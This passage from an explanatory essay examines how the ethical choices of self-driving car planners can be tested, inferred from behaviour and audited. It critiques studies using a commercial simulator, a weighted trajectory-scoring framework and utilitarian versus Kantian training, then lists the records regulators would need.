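Tang and colleagues tried the method on the driver built into VTD, a commercial driving simulator. They don't describe this driver as learned from data, but the tests don't need access to its code. The researchers set the car's speed up to 100 km/h so it couldn't stop in time. With a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane, the car tended to hit the girl. With a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, it hit the pedestrian. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or the rate of violations.

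These results may have little to do with age or species. If the car always swerves left in an emergency, it will hit whoever is there. Swapping the woman and the girl would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a test. If the car then hits the woman, the cause is her position. If it hits the girl again, the software may have detected her later, which would also be a serious fault but need a different repair.

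Two of the relations could also fail a car for reasonable driving. A good driver might slow down more for a child, who could run into the road, but the equal-treatment test would count this as a violation. The casualty test requires the car to hit the smaller group, so a car could fail it by braking in its lane instead of swerving into a bystander, even though UN Regulation 157 restricts such swerves.

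Another approach is to score what the car does. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, compared four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. The car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each trajectory *T* gets a score *S*<sub>i</sub> from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the reasons of a policymaker, who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver, who wants to save time, and a cyclist, who wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The total is

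$$S(T) = B(w) \sum_{i} w_i S_i(T)$$

where the *w*s are weights and *B* is a factor that falls when the weights are unequal. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind lowest. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice abruptly.

The factor *B* is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. But it is the same for all four trajectories, so it can't change which one is chosen for a given set of weights. If one person's weight is 0, *B* reduces every score to 0 and all four tie. Setting a minimum for each weight would be simpler.

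The more useful idea for learned software is to work backwards from a choice to the weights that would explain it. Take an invented case with two considerations. Staying behind scores 1.0 for obeying the rules and 0.4 for the cyclist's comfort, while overtaking scores 0.7 and 0.8. If obeying the rules has weight *w* and comfort 1 − *w*, staying behind wins when

$$0.4 + 0.6w > 0.8 - 0.1w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.57$$

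A car that stays behind therefore drives as if *w* were above 0.57, however its software works. Testing more scenes would narrow the range. If the car's choice in another scene implied a *w* below 0.5, no fixed pair of weights could explain both choices, so either the car's behaviour would be inconsistent or the scores would be missing a consideration.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their framework when approving vehicles, without needing the source code. The inferred weights would still depend on the scoring formulas, so a regulator would have to publish those as well.

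### Training under two moral theories

Developers can also compare the effects of different training. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues trained a program to take over when a simulated car can no longer avoid a collision by braking. The program can keep the car on course or swerve left or right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The correct action under a utilitarian rule is the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties, while under their version of Kant's ethics it is always to stay on course.

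The Kantian program reliably learned its answer. That answer never varies, so a program that ignored the scene could still score 100%, and Mbrice and colleagues treat this run only as a check that the training works.

For the utilitarian program, two people without training in ethics picked the more ethical outcome from each pair they were shown. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the program trained mainly on its scores. The program chose the correct action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers replaced the learned reward with one based directly on the scenarios, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the two people preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would save lives, and that the program learned this preference.

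A dislike of redirecting harm could explain the errors, but it would not obviously make the program treat left and right differently. The program sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. Always swerving left would therefore have produced more correct choices than the trained program made in the test. The reward model may have learned badly because it was trained on so few people's judgements.

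The comparison can't separate these explanations, because it removed the human judgements and the reward model together. A better test would keep the reward model but train it on artificial judgements that always follow the utilitarian rule. If accuracy then rose to about 90%, the human preferences would be the likely cause of the earlier low accuracy, whereas if it stayed low, the likely cause would be the training method. The Kantian run doesn't show which explanation is right, because learning one constant answer is much easier than learning when to swerve.

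The two accuracy figures may not be directly comparable either. The 42.5% equals 17 of the 40 test scenarios, but no whole number out of 40, 160 or 200 gives 90.3%, so that figure probably comes from a different kind of measurement during training. It is also a peak, which tends to overstate a method's accuracy. Repeating each kind of training several times with different random starting values would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

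### What an auditor would need

An outside auditor can repeat a paired comparison only if the operator has kept the records needed to run the planner again. These include the problem as the planner received it, the software version and settings, the rules and weights in force, and the name of whoever last changed them. The auditor also needs the chosen plan and its closest competitors, with their scores, to see how close the decision was to a threshold.

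*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) makes similar demands of systems that adjust their ethical priorities while they operate. If a drone changes its route to avoid disturbing wildlife, its records should include the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind the change, and show that the drone obeyed the law throughout.

For learned software, the auditor would need the training data, the instructions given to the people who labelled the examples, and each person's labels. Mbrice and colleagues kept no statistics on how often the people who labelled their scenarios agreed, which they acknowledge as a limitation. These figures can be calculated now only if the original labels still exist.

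UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs events such as activation of the automated system, requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires owners of autonomous cars to store data such as position, speed and software version in situations such as accidents and near misses. These data help to establish what a car did, but neither rule requires a record of the planner's weights or the trajectories it rejected.

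*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log inputs, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans, which comes closer to what a paired comparison requires. It also advises organizations that use the agents to protect the logs against tampering. This guidance is for AI agents in general and is not legally binding.

Storing every rejected plan would be impractical for a car, because a planner that evaluates 100 trajectories ten times a second rejects more than 3.5 million an hour. But if the planner always produces the same output from the same input, the operator needs to store only the inputs, software and settings. An auditor can then recreate the rejected trajectories for the few seconds under review.
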